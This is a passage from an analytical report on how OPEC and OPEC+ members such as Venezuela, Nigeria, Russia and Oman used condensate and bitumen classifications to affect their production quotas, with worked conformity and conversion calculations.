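The arithmetic also shows why the largest producers had the most power to force a common rule. Venezuela's relabeling costs Kuwait 30 cents on each barrel, whereas the Gulf countries' response costs Venezuela $2. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also had a lot of idle capacity and were rich enough to live with low prices for a while. Poorer and more populous members remembered the 1986 price collapse and could not afford another.

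Kuwait soon showed that a country could flood the market without redefining its oil. When OPEC agreed in November 1988 on new quotas to start in January, Sheikh Ali announced that Kuwait would pump 2 million b/d until then, roughly double its new quota, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Agrees on Quotas, Cut in Production*. MERIP's *OPEC since the Gulf War* (1992) estimates that before 1990 Kuwait and the UAE together added 1 million b/d to OPEC's output by ignoring their quotas, more than five times Venezuela's entire condensate output. Kuwait was defending the definition of a limit it did not respect, so the Venezuelans could reasonably have objected to being singled out over their 40-degree oil.

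### Why one side said 2 million and the other 188,000

Sheikh Ali complained in Vienna that the output counted under the quota could vary by 2 million b/d depending on how members treated condensate. PDVSA reported 188,000 b/d for 1988, less than a tenth of that. Both figures could be right, because his covered all of OPEC and PDVSA's covered only Venezuela.

The 2 million could be the total that members were already producing outside the quota, or the amount of crude that would fall outside it if all 13 members copied Venezuela. For the first, the OPEC Secretariat estimated in December 1989 that members produced 1.9 million b/d of NGLs, which by OPEC's definition include condensate from gas fields (MEES 1989). Venezuela produced 286,000 b/d of condensate and other NGLs in 1988, or about 15 percent of that total. For the second, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia alone accounted for 1 million b/d, so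 a total of 2 million is plausible.

Most of the 1.9 million b/d was propane, butane and other liquids that every member agreed were exempt. The dispute in 1988 was over the oil between 40 and 47 degrees that Venezuela, and perhaps Algeria, had stopped counting. Venezuela's share of that oil was no more than the 188,000 b/d. Sheikh Ali's figure makes sense as a warning about what would happen if everyone relabeled, but it greatly overstates how much oil had already been relabeled.

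### The settlement of November 1989

The experts' committee of October 1988 apparently did not end the argument, since MEES reported that it continued until the Vienna conference of November 1989. Mommer, however, writes that the discussion ended in 1988, when the OPEC Conference passed a formal resolution defining condensates "with technical and scientific precision".

Venezuela's plans fit the later date a little better. In March 1989 PDVSA expected to produce 190,000 b/d of condensate that year, slightly more than in 1988. If a strict definition had bound Venezuela since the previous autumn, its reported condensate should have fallen, unless nearly all of it met the definition. Perhaps the Conference approved a text in 1988 and Venezuela accepted its consequences only a year later.

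No published account states how many barrels Venezuela had to start counting again, but the quotas agreed at the same conference give some indication. The Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Reaches Accord on Production Ceiling* includes a table in which Venezuela's quota rises from 1.812 million b/d to 1.945 million for the first half of 1990. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Nigeria and Algeria received almost exactly the same increase of 7.3 percent, so Venezuela got no special allowance for reclassified condensate and no visible penalty.

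The quota increase was 133,000 b/d. If the settlement reclassified that much condensate as crude, Venezuela could absorb it without closing any wells, but it gave up the growth that other members got. If the settlement reclassified less, Venezuela gained room to produce more. In either case, it kept the exemption for whatever met the common definition but lost the right to set its own definition, which would have let it lower the cutoff again whenever it needed money.

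A good definition can do little if members are unwilling to comply. At the same conference, the UAE's minister signed the accord, which gave his country a quota of about 1.1 million b/d, and then told reporters that it would limit itself to 2 million.

### Orimulsion, the heavy oil that PDVSA called bitumen

While OPEC argued over Venezuela's lightest oil, PDVSA was preparing to take some of its heaviest out of the quota. The Orinoco Belt, in the east of the country, holds huge reserves of extra-heavy oil that flows underground but is too thick to flow at the surface. PDVSA's research institute found that power stations could burn an emulsion of about 70 percent of this oil and 30 percent water, held together by a small amount of additive. The company began marketing it as Orimulsion in 1988, according to Campo Marquina's *Orimulsión y desarrollo económico* (2005). It sold the fuel as "liquid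 coal" for about $1.10 to $1.30 a barrel, when heavy fuel oil cost about $19, according to a 1990 New York Times report quoted in Caracas Chronicles' *Handles like oil, priced like coal* (2012).

Mommer argues that PDVSA took its reasoning from the condensate debate. If condensate was exempt because it wasn't liquid in the reservoir, PDVSA could claim that Orinoco oil, which wasn't liquid at the surface, wasn't crude either. The company called the oil natural bitumen. OPEC had defined condensate but, Mommer says, had never formally defined crude oil, because nobody had needed a definition.

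Orimulsion stayed outside the quota. In January 1993 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries, began to report the bitumen in Orimulsion together with NGLs. In 1996 the Venezuelan Congress approved an Orimulsion project with private partners and exempted its output from the country's commitments to international organizations. Yet that same year the energy ministry adopted a definition of crude that would have included Orinoco oil, because it required crude to be liquid in the reservoir but not at the surface.

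Campo Marquina thinks the exemption was justified. The IEA, the US Geological Survey and other bodies all classed the raw material as bitumen, and he finds it hard to believe that PDVSA had persuaded them all to do so. He also thinks the quota made Orimulsion more valuable than it looked. By Mommer's figures for 2002, a barrel of extra-heavy oil earned $16.31 when PDVSA blended it with lighter crude and $5.07 as Orimulsion. Former executives put the Orimulsion figure closer to $10. But a country that has reached its quota can't sell the blended barrel, so it must either sell the oil as Orimulsion or leave it in the ground. Campo Marquina treats oil left in the ground as worth little because Venezuela has so much of it. Someone who expected prices to rise would disagree, and prices did rise. Venezuela reversed the bitumen classification in 2004 and stopped making Orimulsion at the end of 2006,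 when, according to Mommer, selling the oil at coal prices meant a discount of more than $50 a barrel.

The classification of Orinoco oil continued to affect Venezuela's position in OPEC. In 1998, after Venezuela's minister had misreported its production, OPEC began to judge members' output by the estimates of six secondary sources, including the IEA. In July 2002 the IEA stopped counting Orinoco oil as crude if it was upgraded into a lighter synthetic oil. This lowered its estimate of Venezuela's crude output by 300,000 b/d, and Mommer says the other secondary sources followed. The IEA later reversed the decision and moved about 600,000 b/d back into crude, according to Oil & Gas Journal, but kept excluding some 160,000 b/d of Orimulsion. Mommer maintained in 2010 that the agency's estimate still omitted the upgraded oil.

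By then the government of Hugo Chávez wanted its heavy oil counted. In 2008 OPEC used the secondary sources to set Venezuela's reference output at 2.35 million b/d, and the government protested that it produced 3.054 million. The lower figure reduced Venezuela's share of that year's cuts from about 473,000 b/d to 364,000, but left it with less than 9 percent of the group's total allocation.

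## Disputes over single fields: Nigeria

The 1989 settlement stopped OPEC's members from writing their own definitions of condensate, but a government could still argue that a particular field met the shared definition. Since 2017, Nigerian officials have argued this about two deepwater fields, Agbami and Egina. Agbami produces very light oil and its classification is borderline, but Egina's oil is heavier than Brent.

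One field can decide whether a country appears to have made its promised cut. In July 2020 Nigeria pumped about 1.56 million b/d. The Agbami field supplied 160,000 b/d of that, which was roughly a tenth of Nigeria's output but equal to 38 percent of the 417,000 b/d cut it had promised.

### Akpo, Agbami and Egina

Nigeria has a third deepwater field, Akpo, that makes a useful comparison because nobody disputes its label.

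| | Akpo | Agbami | Egina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Total | Chevron | Total |
| API gravity (degrees) | similar to Agbami | about 47.9 | about 27 |
| Exports in 2018 (b/d) | 104,000 | 211,000 | none until 2019 |
| Nigerian officials' label | condensate | condensate | condensate in 2019, crude later |
| Sellers' label | condensate | light, sweet crude | medium, sweet crude |

Total has always described Akpo as a gas and condensate field, and traders told George that it was the only substantial Nigerian grade sold as condensate. By contrast, Agbami's owners Chevron, Equinor of Norway and Famfa Oil of Nigeria all called its oil crude on their websites, according to S&P Global (2020).

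Refiners pay almost the same for Agbami as for Akpo. The *2018 Nigerian Oil and Gas Industry Annual Report* (2020), from the Department of Petroleum Resources, then Nigeria's oil regulator, gives average 2018 prices of $70.85 a barrel for Agbami and $70.83 for Akpo. The two prices stayed within 36 cents of each other every year from 2014 to 2018, while Bonny, an ordinary Nigerian light crude, sold for about $1.50 more than either in 2018. The condensate label therefore probably does little for Agbami's price, but it is valuable to the government because it takes the barrels out of the quota.

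Egina has much less in common with the other two. At 27 degrees its oil would have failed even Venezuela's old 40-degree cutoff.

### From exemption to quota, 2017 to 2019

How Nigeria labeled its output mattered little while it had no limit to meet. OPEC exempted it from the cuts agreed in late 2016 because militants had been attacking pipelines in the Niger Delta, and Nigeria promised only to cap its crude at 1.8 million b/d once production stabilized. By August 2017, OPEC's secondary sources estimated its output at just above that level.

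The oil minister, Emmanuel Ibe Kachikwu, said that 450,000 b/d of July's output was condensate, while outside estimates ranged from 200,000 to 250,000 b/d. The Agbami field helps explain the gap. According to the regulator's tables, it supplied 235,000 of the roughly 401,000 b/d of condensate that Nigeria exported in 2017. Without Agbami, exports labelled as condensate were only about 167,000 b/d, though companies also blended some condensate into their crude. The IEA began counting Agbami as condensate in late 2016, and by its figures Nigeria's crude output had not reached 1.8 million b/d since November 2015. Whether Nigeria had to start restraining its output therefore depended largely on how Agbami was classified.

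The exemption ended in 2019, when Nigeria accepted a cut of 53,000 b/d and a quota of 1.685 million b/d. Egina was starting up at the same time, and Total expected it to reach about 200,000 b/d. In January Kachikwu told reporters that his ministry had to work out how much of the new oil was crude and how much condensate. "If it is condensates then obviously we smile," he said, E&P reported. His claim was fairly careful, since a field can produce both. Maikanti Baru, the head of the state-owned Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC), went further. Asked whether Egina would count against the quota, he said it was "not part of the volumes we look at", according to National Daily's *Egina crude stream to fall outside OPEC cuts, says NNPC*.

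OPEC still raised Nigeria's ceiling in October 2019, from 1.685 million to 1.774 million b/d, because of the new Egina field, as Katsoulas (2019) explains in *Crude Oil Trade*. It probably did so by raising Nigeria's baseline. The old quota was 3 percent below a baseline of 1.738 million b/d, and the new one was 3 percent below 1.829 million, the baseline used for Nigeria in the much larger cuts of 2020. If so, the baseline rose by 91,000 b/d for a field that had exported nothing in October 2018, the month from which OPEC+ calculated most members' cuts.

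NNPC then announced full compliance for November 2019. According to Argus' *Viewpoint* (2019), its tally omitted about 200,000 b/d from Egina, which NNPC still considered condensate even though the oil did not fit OPEC's definition. If NNPC's figure was exactly at the ceiling, output including Egina was about 200,000 b/d over it. Nigeria's regulator listed Egina as crude in the annual report it published in 2020, and by August of that year NNPC did too. The dispute then moved to Agbami.

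### The case for calling Agbami condensate

The ministry had a better argument here because it relied on its laboratory (PVT) analysis of the reservoir fluid, the appropriate test under OPEC's published definition. If the fluid was a gas underground, Agbami's output is condensate, regardless of what Chevron calls it.

Outsiders could not check the analysis, and there was evidence against it. When Agbami started up in 2008, its partners called it a crude oil field that also produced some natural gas liquids. Traders said the oil did not come from a gas condensate field. Chevron, as operator, was in the best position to know, but the phrase "light, sweet crude" on a company's website describes the oil for refiners and is weak evidence about the reservoir. The IEA's decision gives the ministry some outside support, but the agency declined to explain it. Oil of 47.9 degrees could plausibly come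 from either kind of reservoir, so outsiders can't tell who was right without the test results.

In August 2020 the ministry was asking Chevron and Equinor to change their label for Agbami. This was a sensible tactic, since Platts counted Agbami as crude mainly because the sellers labelled it that way. A new label would have weakened Platts's case even if the oil and its buyers stayed the same.

Three of OPEC's six secondary sources, including Platts and Argus, counted Agbami as crude, and the other three did not. OPEC's average for Nigeria would therefore have included about half of the field's output, which matched neither classification.

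### What the label was worth in July 2020

Platts estimated Nigeria's crude output in July 2020 at 1.56 million b/d, including Agbami. Nigeria's quota was 1.412 million, which is the baseline of 1.829 million less the promised cut of 417,000. Conformity is the cut made divided by the cut promised:

(1,829,000 − 1,560,000) ÷ 417,000 = 65 percent

If Agbami's 160,000 b/d is condensate, crude output falls to 1.4 million b/d:

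(1,829,000 − 1,400,000) ÷ 417,000 = 103 percent

Excluding Agbami from its output changes Nigeria from a member that OPEC+ was pressing to cut more to one that had cut slightly more than it promised. But this compares output without Agbami to a baseline that still includes it. SSESSMENTS's *Nigeria Asks For OPEC+ Quota Reevaluation* (2020) pointed out that reclassifying the field might therefore mean revising the October 2018 baseline.

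Suppose Agbami also produced 160,000 b/d in the baseline month. Without it the baseline is 1.669 million b/d. Nigeria had promised to cut 22.8 percent of its baseline, which now comes to about 380,500 b/d:

(1,669,000 − 1,400,000) ÷ 380,500 = 71 percent

Nigeria has still cut only 269,000 b/d, as in the first calculation, but conformity rises a little because the promised cut is smaller. Treating Agbami as condensate in both the baseline and current output therefore adds 6 points. The other 32 points of the apparent gain come from removing the field from current output but not from the baseline. Nigeria would also still have been about 112,000 b/d above its recalculated quota of 1.288 million b/d.

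The result depends on how much Agbami oil the baseline contained. The regulator reported exports of 5,466,553 barrels for October 2018, or about 176,000 b/d, but a single month's exports are a rough guide to production. A tanker that loaded a million barrels on 1 November instead of 31 October would have lowered the October average by 32,000 b/d. The 2018 average was 211,000 b/d, and George reported exports of up to 250,000 b/d in 2017.

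| Agbami output removed from the baseline (b/d) | Basis | Conformity without Agbami |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline left unchanged | 103% |
| 88,000 | half of October 2018 exports | 86% |
| 160,000 | same as July 2020 | 71% |
| 176,000 | October 2018 exports | 67% |
| 211,000 | average 2018 exports | 59% |
| 250,000 | top of the range for 2017 | 50% |

If the baseline included about 188,000 b/d from Agbami, reclassifying the field would not have changed Nigeria's conformity. Nigeria's output in July 2020 was 85 percent of its baseline, and Agbami's 160,000 b/d was 85 percent of 188,000. Removing a field that had declined as much as the rest of the country would have left conformity at 65 percent. If Agbami had declined more than that, as the 2018 average suggests, an evenhanded reclassification would have lowered Nigeria's conformity.

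The row for 88,000 b/d is the most favorable to the ministry. It would apply if OPEC had taken Nigeria's baseline from an average in which only half of the sources counted Agbami. The ministry could then fairly complain that Platts was comparing all of Agbami's current output with a baseline that included half of it. But OPEC's own average would not have had this problem. If the six sources agreed on everything except Agbami, their July average would have been 1.48 million b/d, a conformity of 84 percent. Removing the rest of the field from both the baseline and the July average would have raised conformity only to 86 percent.

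### OPEC's refusal in November 2020

Nigeria had an urgent reason to press the point. OPEC+ had asked it for compensation cuts of 283,000 b/d between August and December 2020 for earlier overproduction. Its economy had entered a recession, and President Muhammadu Buhari asked OPEC to consider its "200 million poor people" when sharing out cuts, according to S&P Global's *Nigeria asks OPEC to review repercussions of output strategy* (2020). Agbami was producing around 140,000 b/d by then.

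In November Nigeria asked OPEC to reevaluate its quota, arguing that Agbami was condensate, and the Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee refused. Argus' *Opec+ facing quota resistance ahead of ministerial meet* quotes the letter from OPEC's president, Abdelmajid Attar, which said that any country's attempt to revise its quota would create "damaging mistrust in the credibility of Opec+" and encourage others to ask for changes. SweetCrudeReports' *OPEC+ panel to hold informal online talks on Saturday* (2020) also reports a warning from Algeria, which held the presidency, that changing quotas could lead to a market collapse.

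None of these reasons concerns the reservoir. Attar could have asked for the laboratory results, or offered to reclassify Agbami if Nigeria accepted a lower baseline. But his worry about other countries was reasonable. South Sudan was already saying it wanted a new quota because some of its fields had resumed production, and any member with a light stream could have made Nigeria's argument. Attar refused Nigeria's request as Algeria's energy minister, though the Gulf states had accused Algeria in 1988 of exempting its own light oil.

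Nigeria then met its quota with Agbami counted as crude. Platts put Nigeria's output at 1.43 million b/d in December 2020, below the quota of 1.495 million, mainly because a fire had disrupted the Qua Iboe export terminal. In March 2021 OPEC thanked Nigeria for reaching full conformity in January and compensating for all its overproduction. Arbiterz's *Nigeria's Agbami* concluded that Nigeria had finally accepted that the field produced crude, and valued the 140,000 b/d at $874 million a quarter, or about $69 a barrel.

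That conclusion was premature. Nigeria's regulator still counted Agbami as condensate in its figures for January to September 2025, according to Hallmark News' *Nigeria's oil output rises to 454m barrels in nine months* (2025), and Platts still counted it as crude. Agbami's output had declined to about 80,000 b/d by then, so the disagreement involved half as many barrels as in July 2020.

After failing to change the label, Nigeria asked for a higher baseline. In 2021 Kachikwu's successor, Timipre Sylva, argued that OPEC had based the quota on output during the Niger Delta crisis and requested 2.2 million b/d, according to Argus' *Nigeria hopeful Opec+ will grant baseline change*. This would have added 371,000 b/d to the baseline, more than twice Agbami's output. Sylva had reason to be hopeful because OPEC+ had just raised the baselines of five other countries. Instead, Nigeria's quota fell,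 and it has been 1.5 million b/d since the start of 2024.

### The plan to grow through condensate

Nigerian officials have also said they would produce more condensate whose classification is not in dispute. In January 2021 Mele Kyari, then head of NNPC, said the company was looking for new sources of condensate because the OPEC+ cut did not restrict it, according to S&P Global's *Nigeria compliant with OPEC+ cuts but will pump more condensate* (2021). In July 2025 the oil minister, Heineken Lokpobiri, told S&P Global (2025) that Nigeria was aiming for 3 million b/d of liquids in 2030 and that the growth would not break its quota because the additional barrels would be condensate.

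He added that OPEC need not fear the increase because new Nigerian refineries would use the oil. But quotas apply to output, not exports, so refining crude domestically would not exempt it, and condensate is exempt anyway.

The plan is hard to believe. If crude stays at the quota of 1.5 million b/d, reaching 3 million b/d would take 1.5 million b/d of condensate, about eight times what Nigeria produced in October 2026. Ministers have also tended to give higher estimates of current condensate output than the regulator has.

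| Date | Who gave the figure | Condensate (b/d) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Kachikwu | 450,000 |
| 2017 average | regulator, exports only | 401,000 |
| November 2018 | Baru | 400,000 |
| 2018 average | regulator, exports only | 364,000 |
| January 2019 | Kachikwu | 350,000 |
| December 2020 | regulator | 348,000 |
| August 2024 | regulator | 220,000 |
| July 2025 | Lokpobiri | 300,000 |
| August 2025 | regulator | 197,000 |
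| November 2025 | regulator | 196,000 |
| October 2026 | regulator | about 177,000 |

The figures for 2018 and 2020 come from Akintayo (2018), The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria's December oil output below fiscal projection* and the regulator's annual report. Those for August 2024 and 2025 come from Addeh (2025), *NUPRC Reports 5.5% Rise in Crude Oil Output in August*. Condensate output has roughly halved since Kyari announced that Nigeria would produce more of it, and Agbami accounts for most of the decline since 2018. But crude output rose from 1.17 million b/d in December 2020, when the Qua Iboe fire was reducing it, to about 1.5 million b/d in 2026.

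Ikemesit Effiong, a partner at the consultancy SBM Intelligence, nonetheless thought the minister might be right. Most of Nigeria's condensate comes from offshore fields, away from the theft and sabotage that have reduced onshore output, so its output should be somewhat easier to raise than that of crude. He suggested Akpo, Usan and Egina as the most likely places for growth. However, the regulator lists Usan and Egina as crude streams, so Nigeria would have to find separate condensate there or reopen the argument over how they are classified. The onshore wells that Lokpobiri hoped to restart first also produce crude, as far as S&P Global could tell.

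Lokpobiri has been seeking a higher quota at the same time. In October 2025 he planned to ask OPEC for 2 million b/d, according to New Telegraph's *Nigeria Fails To Meet OPEC Quota For 3 Consecutive Months* (2025), although Nigeria was struggling to produce 1.5 million. On 29 November 2026 he announced that the capacity audit for the 2027 baselines had put Nigeria's capacity above its current quota. Financial Watch's *OPEC Assesses Nigeria's Oil Capacity Above Current Quota* (2026) notes that his statement did not give the assessed capacity.

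Nigeria produced 1.687 million b/d in October 2026, of which 1.51 million was crude and about 177,000 was condensate, according to Vanguard's *Nigeria crude oil production hits 1.68mbpd* (2026). The regulator, now called the Nigerian Upstream Petroleum Regulatory Commission, presented this as 101 percent of the quota and the sixth month in a row in which Nigeria had met it, treating the quota as a target rather than a maximum. OPEC put October crude at 1.54 million b/d, according to Mediafax's *Producția mondială de țiței a crescut în octombrie*. The 30,000 b/d difference is roughly what one would expect if half of the secondary sources still counted Agbami, but ordinary errors in estimating output could also explain it.

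## Changing the rule by agreement: Russia and Oman from 2019

Nigeria asked OPEC to reclassify one field under the existing rule, whereas Russia asked OPEC+ in 2019 to change the rule itself. At the time, quotas for OPEC members covered only crude oil, while those for Russia, Oman, Kazakhstan and the other non-OPEC countries in the group also covered condensate. In Vienna on 6 December 2019, ministers agreed to exclude condensate from all quotas from January 2020.

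### Russia's missed target

Russia had promised to produce 228,000 b/d less in 2019 than in October 2018. Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Set to Debate Oil-Cut Cheating as Russia Seeks Rule Change* (2019) reports that Russia met the target in only three months of the year, when chemical contamination shut a major pipeline. Alexander Novak, then the energy minister, was at the time blaming the excess on new natural gas fields. Gazprom and Novatek, Russia's biggest gas producers, were raising output to export more gas, which also produced more condensate.

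Under a combined limit, each extra barrel of condensate from a gas field forced a Russian oil company to pump one barrel less of crude. In late November the oil companies met Novak and proposed leaving condensate out of the limit, according to Hart Energy's *Russia signals no change*. VTB Capital, a Russian investment bank, expected Rosneft, Gazprom Neft and Novatek to benefit most.

Novak argued that OPEC's own members didn't count condensate. Neftegaz.RU's *Russia preparing calculations to exclude condensate from OPEC quota* reports that he also argued the deal shouldn't cover Russia's condensate because Russia didn't export it. Exports were small. Argus Media puts them at 1.75 million tonnes in 2018, about 40,000 b/d or roughly 4 percent of output, although companies also blended some condensate into pipeline crude. But when a Russian plant runs on condensate instead of crude, Russia has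 more crude to export.

### The decision of December 2019

FXStreet's *Novak says OPEC+ committee recommends excluding numbers on gas condensate* (2019) reports that a ministerial panel recommended excluding condensate for all non-OPEC members on 5 December, and that Novak said every OPEC+ country agreed. The full meeting approved the exclusion the next day, along with a further 500,000 b/d of cuts for the first quarter of 2020. The official communiqué, reprinted by Majorwaves Energy Report (2019), gives the new cuts but doesn't mention condensate. Most public details of the change came from Novak.

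Ministers took condensate out of both the baseline and current output. Russia had produced 11.421 million b/d in October 2018, of which Novak said 795,000 was condensate, so its baseline became 10.626 million b/d of crude. The quota fell from 11.19 million to 10.40 million b/d, according to calculations in a Platts report, *Russia produced 833,000 b/d of condensate in Nov* (2019). Russia still had to cut 228,000 b/d, and the new agreement raised this to about 300,000.

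A day earlier, Novak had put condensate output in the baseline month at 760,000 b/d, according to TASS's *Russia was producing 760,000 bpd of gas condensate in October 2018* (2019). The later, higher figure was less favorable to Russia. If total output was the same, the 760,000 b/d estimate would have left a crude baseline of 10.661 million b/d and let Russia pump another 35,000 b/d. Outsiders had no separate data to check either number.

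Novak also said that Russia's crude output in November 2019 was 232,000 b/d below the new baseline. Condensate had meanwhile risen from 795,000 to 833,000 b/d. These figures give Russia's conformity with its old pledge of 228,000 b/d under both rules:

| What the quota covers | October 2018 (b/d) | November 2019 (b/d) | Cut (b/d) | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude and condensate | 11,421,000 | 11,227,000 | 194,000 | 85% |
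| Crude only | 10,626,000 | 10,394,000 | 232,000 | 102% |

Novak also gave 85 percent for the old system, according to BOFIT's *OPEC and Russia agree on further cuts in oil production* (2019), a review by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The whole gain of 17 points comes from the 38,000 b/d growth in condensate. Russia only just complied, though. The Platts report puts November crude at 10.41 million b/d, slightly above the new quota, and conformity on that figure would have been 95 percent.

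The gain from excluding condensate was larger in December. Bloomberg's *How Russia Aims to Show OPEC+ Compliance This Quarter* (2020) reports that crude was 234,000 b/d below the baseline and condensate 58,000 b/d above it. Conformity was therefore 103 percent for crude alone and 77 percent for the two together. Some of the rise in condensate since November was probably seasonal, because Russia produces more gas in winter.

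The increase in Russia's promised cut from 228,000 to 300,000 b/d was also smaller than it looked. If condensate stayed at December's level, cutting crude by 300,000 b/d would lower crude and condensate together by only 242,000, which is 14,000 more than the old pledge required. If condensate rose by another 14,000 b/d, Russia would be holding back no more oil than under the old pledge, although its stated obligation had grown by almost a third. *Russia Wins Oil Concessions at Key OPEC+ Meeting* (The Moscow Times, 2019) called the exclusion of condensate a major technical concession, and these figures support that description.

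Russia could have asked for a smaller cut. Its original cut of 228,000 b/d was 2 percent of the combined baseline, and 2 percent of the crude baseline would have been about 212,500 b/d. Keeping the original figure meant Russia had to cut some 15,000 b/d more, which offset part of its gain.

Russia's request was also easier to accept than the one Nigeria made a year later. Russia proposed a general rule that other members already followed, and gave up 795,000 b/d of its baseline in return. Nigeria wanted a ruling on one disputed field, and its strongest argument depended on leaving its baseline unchanged. Russia's importance probably helped too. Little of the alliance would have remained without its largest non-OPEC producer, and Saudi Arabia wanted deeper cuts from everyone at that meeting.

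### Novak's defense

Novak told Bloomberg TV that the change was not a loophole and only brought Russia into line with the rest of the group, according to Gulf Times. He is right about equal treatment, since the same liquid should count the same way whether it is Saudi or Russian. The immediate gain was small because the ministers had adjusted the baseline. Russia's 38,000 b/d in November was about 0.3 percent of its output.

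The exemption was also a reasonable answer to the problem Novak described, at least for the end of the year. In November and December, condensate output grew by slightly more than the amount by which Russia missed its old target, so that growth explains the whole miss. It explains much less of the third-quarter miss if The Moscow Times is right that Russia was then pumping 250,000 b/d too much.

But the same rule doesn't benefit all members equally. Once baselines have been adjusted, a country whose condensate output is flat gains nothing from the exclusion, while a country with new gas fields can raise its total output by a barrel for each barrel of condensate growth. Novak asked for the change because he expected more condensate. The new rule let Russia's total output rise with its condensate, which the old rule had prevented.

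Novak also argued that a loophole was impossible because the ministry calculated crude and condensate output "field by field, crude variety by crude variety". This would stop companies from misleading the ministry, but the ministry could still mislead OPEC+ unless outsiders could see the same data. Novak promised that they would, and said Russia had agreed to send figures from its computerized tracking system to the agencies that monitor the group. In its first report under the new rule, for December 2019, the ministry published only the changes in crude and condensate output, not the totals.

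### Oman's larger gain

Oman supported Russia's request and gained more from it than Russia did, relative to its size. It was starting up large condensate-producing projects, including the Khazzan gas field. In October 2019 it pumped 157,000 b/d of condensate, up from 113,000 b/d a year earlier (Packham, 2019, *Oman backs call to exclude condensate from Opec+ deal*). It had held crude output down to 815,000 b/d, the lowest since 2013, to stay near its limit of 970,000 b/d for crude and condensate combined.

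Salim al-Aufi, undersecretary of Oman's oil ministry, told Argus that if the other members stopped counting condensate, they "would want us to reduce our crude production". Whether Oman had to make such a cut depended on which month's condensate output the ministers subtracted from its baseline.

They used October 2018 as the baseline. MEES (2019) gives Oman's output for that month as 995,000 b/d, including 883,000 of crude. If Oman still had to cut 25,000 b/d, as under the old limit, its quota would be 858,000 b/d of crude, leaving aside its share of the extra cuts agreed in December. That is 43,000 more than the 815,000 it was pumping. With condensate at 157,000 b/d, Oman could produce 1,015,000 b/d in total and still have 100 percent conformity, although this is 20,000 more than it produced in October 2018, before it had made any cut.

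If the ministers had subtracted the condensate that Oman was producing in October 2019, its baseline would have been 838,000 b/d. Its quota would have been 813,000 b/d, almost exactly what it already pumped, so it would have gained almost nothing. Instead, 44,000 b/d of new condensate stayed in the baseline as crude. This was more than Russia's 38,000 b/d, although Oman's output was less than a tenth of Russia's.

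Omani condensate averaged 130,000 b/d in 2019, 189,000 in 2020 and a record 234,000 in 2024, according to MEES (2025), which attributes the increases to the rule change. That probably overstates the rule's effect, since the rise began before December 2019 and the condensate was produced along with gas that Oman wanted anyway. The change mainly meant that Oman did not have to cut a barrel of crude for each new barrel of condensate.

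Oman's total output averaged 992,600 b/d in 2024, according to Zawya's *Oman oil exports dip 0.1% by end-2025* (2026). That was only 2,400 b/d below its October 2018 level. Subtracting condensate, which OPEC+ does not count, leaves about 759,000 b/d of crude, 124,000 b/d or 14 percent below October 2018.

| | October 2018 (b/d) | October 2019 (b/d) | 2024 (b/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 883,000 | 815,000 | about 759,000 |
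| Condensate | 113,000 | 157,000 | 234,000 |
| Condensate as a share of the total | 11% | 16% | 24% |

In January 2026 Oman produced 1,024,300 b/d in total, according to Zawya's *Oman's oil output rises 3.7% to 31mln barrels in January* (2026). The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) puts its crude output at about 810,000 b/d, in line with its quota. The difference implies about 210,000 b/d of condensate. By August total output had risen to 1.168 million b/d, according to Gulam's *Oman oil output rises 11.9% to 270mn barrels through August* (2026), while the crude quota was at most 841,000 b/d. Unless condensate output had grown by more than 100,000 b/d in seven months, Oman was exceeding its crude quota.

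### Russian tonnes and OPEC+ barrels

Dividing output into crude and condensate is fairly easy for Oman but harder for Russia. The usual source for Russia was CDU-TEK, an Energy Ministry unit whose data combined the two in one figure, in tonnes. OPEC+ sets quotas for crude alone, in barrels, so analysts have to estimate the condensate share and then convert tonnes to barrels.

The number of barrels in a tonne depends on density:

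barrels per tonne = 6.29 ÷ density in tonnes per cubic meter

A tonne of lighter oil fills more barrels. The EIA's *Country Analysis Brief* (2025) puts the API gravity of Urals, the main Russian export crude, at 30 to 32 degrees. At 31 degrees its density is about 0.871, which gives 7.22 barrels per tonne. A condensate of 55 degrees has a density of about 0.759, which gives 8.3 barrels per tonne.

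Analysts use different barrels-per-tonne factors for Russia. Interfax's *Russian oil and condensate output so far in April up 2.5%* (2021) uses 7.22 for crude and notes that the average changes with the mix of grades. Bloomberg used 7.33, for example in *Russian oil output climbs in line with OPEC quota deal* (Khrennikova, 2021), and Argus (2021) used 7.3.

Russia produced 1.434 million tonnes a day of crude and condensate in the first half of April 2021, according to Interfax. Condensate data came out a month late, so Interfax subtracted February's figure of 109,000 tonnes a day and estimated crude output at 1.325 million tonnes a day. Russia's quota, which excluded condensate, was 9.379 million b/d.

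| Barrels per tonne | Crude output (million b/d) | Above the quota (b/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.22 | 9.57 | 188,000 |
| 7.33 | 9.71 | 333,000 |

Russia was over its quota with either conversion factor, but the higher one adds about 146,000 b/d to the excess, nearly four times the condensate growth that the rule change had exempted in November 2019. The choice between two ordinary conversion factors therefore mattered more than the definition OPEC+ ministers had spent two days on in Vienna.

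The lower result is probably more accurate. If crude has 7.22 barrels per tonne and condensate 8.3, the mixture Russia produced in April 2021 averages (1.325 × 7.22 + 0.109 × 8.3) ÷ 1.434, or 7.30. Argus used this factor for total output, and Bloomberg's is close to it. Both were converting the mixture, whereas Interfax had already removed the condensate. Applying 7.33 to crude alone treats it as lighter than it is.

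Interfax's estimate has other errors. Condensate output usually falls in spring along with gas production, and part of the Sakhalin 2 gas project was idle for nearly all of March. If condensate output in April was 10 percent below February's level, Russia was producing about 79,000 b/d more crude than Interfax estimated.

Interfax's conformity figure of 88 percent also implies that OPEC+ used a baseline of about 11 million b/d for Russia in 2021. That is about 370,000 b/d higher than the crude-only figure Novak announced in December 2019, which was Russia's October 2018 output of 10.626 million b/d. Argus puts Russian output in early 2020, before the pandemic, at 10.5 million. The higher baseline restored nearly half of the 795,000 b/d that Russia gave up when the ministers removed condensate, and it let Russia report a larger cut without any change in pumping.

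The conversion factor also affects estimates of condensate output. The 109,000 tonnes a day equals 799,000 b/d at 7.33 barrels per tonne and 905,000 b/d at 8.3. This may be why Argus Media, which used the higher factor, put Russia's 2018 condensate output at 885,000 to 1 million b/d, while Novak gave 795,000 b/d for October 2018.

### Russia's condensate output since 2023

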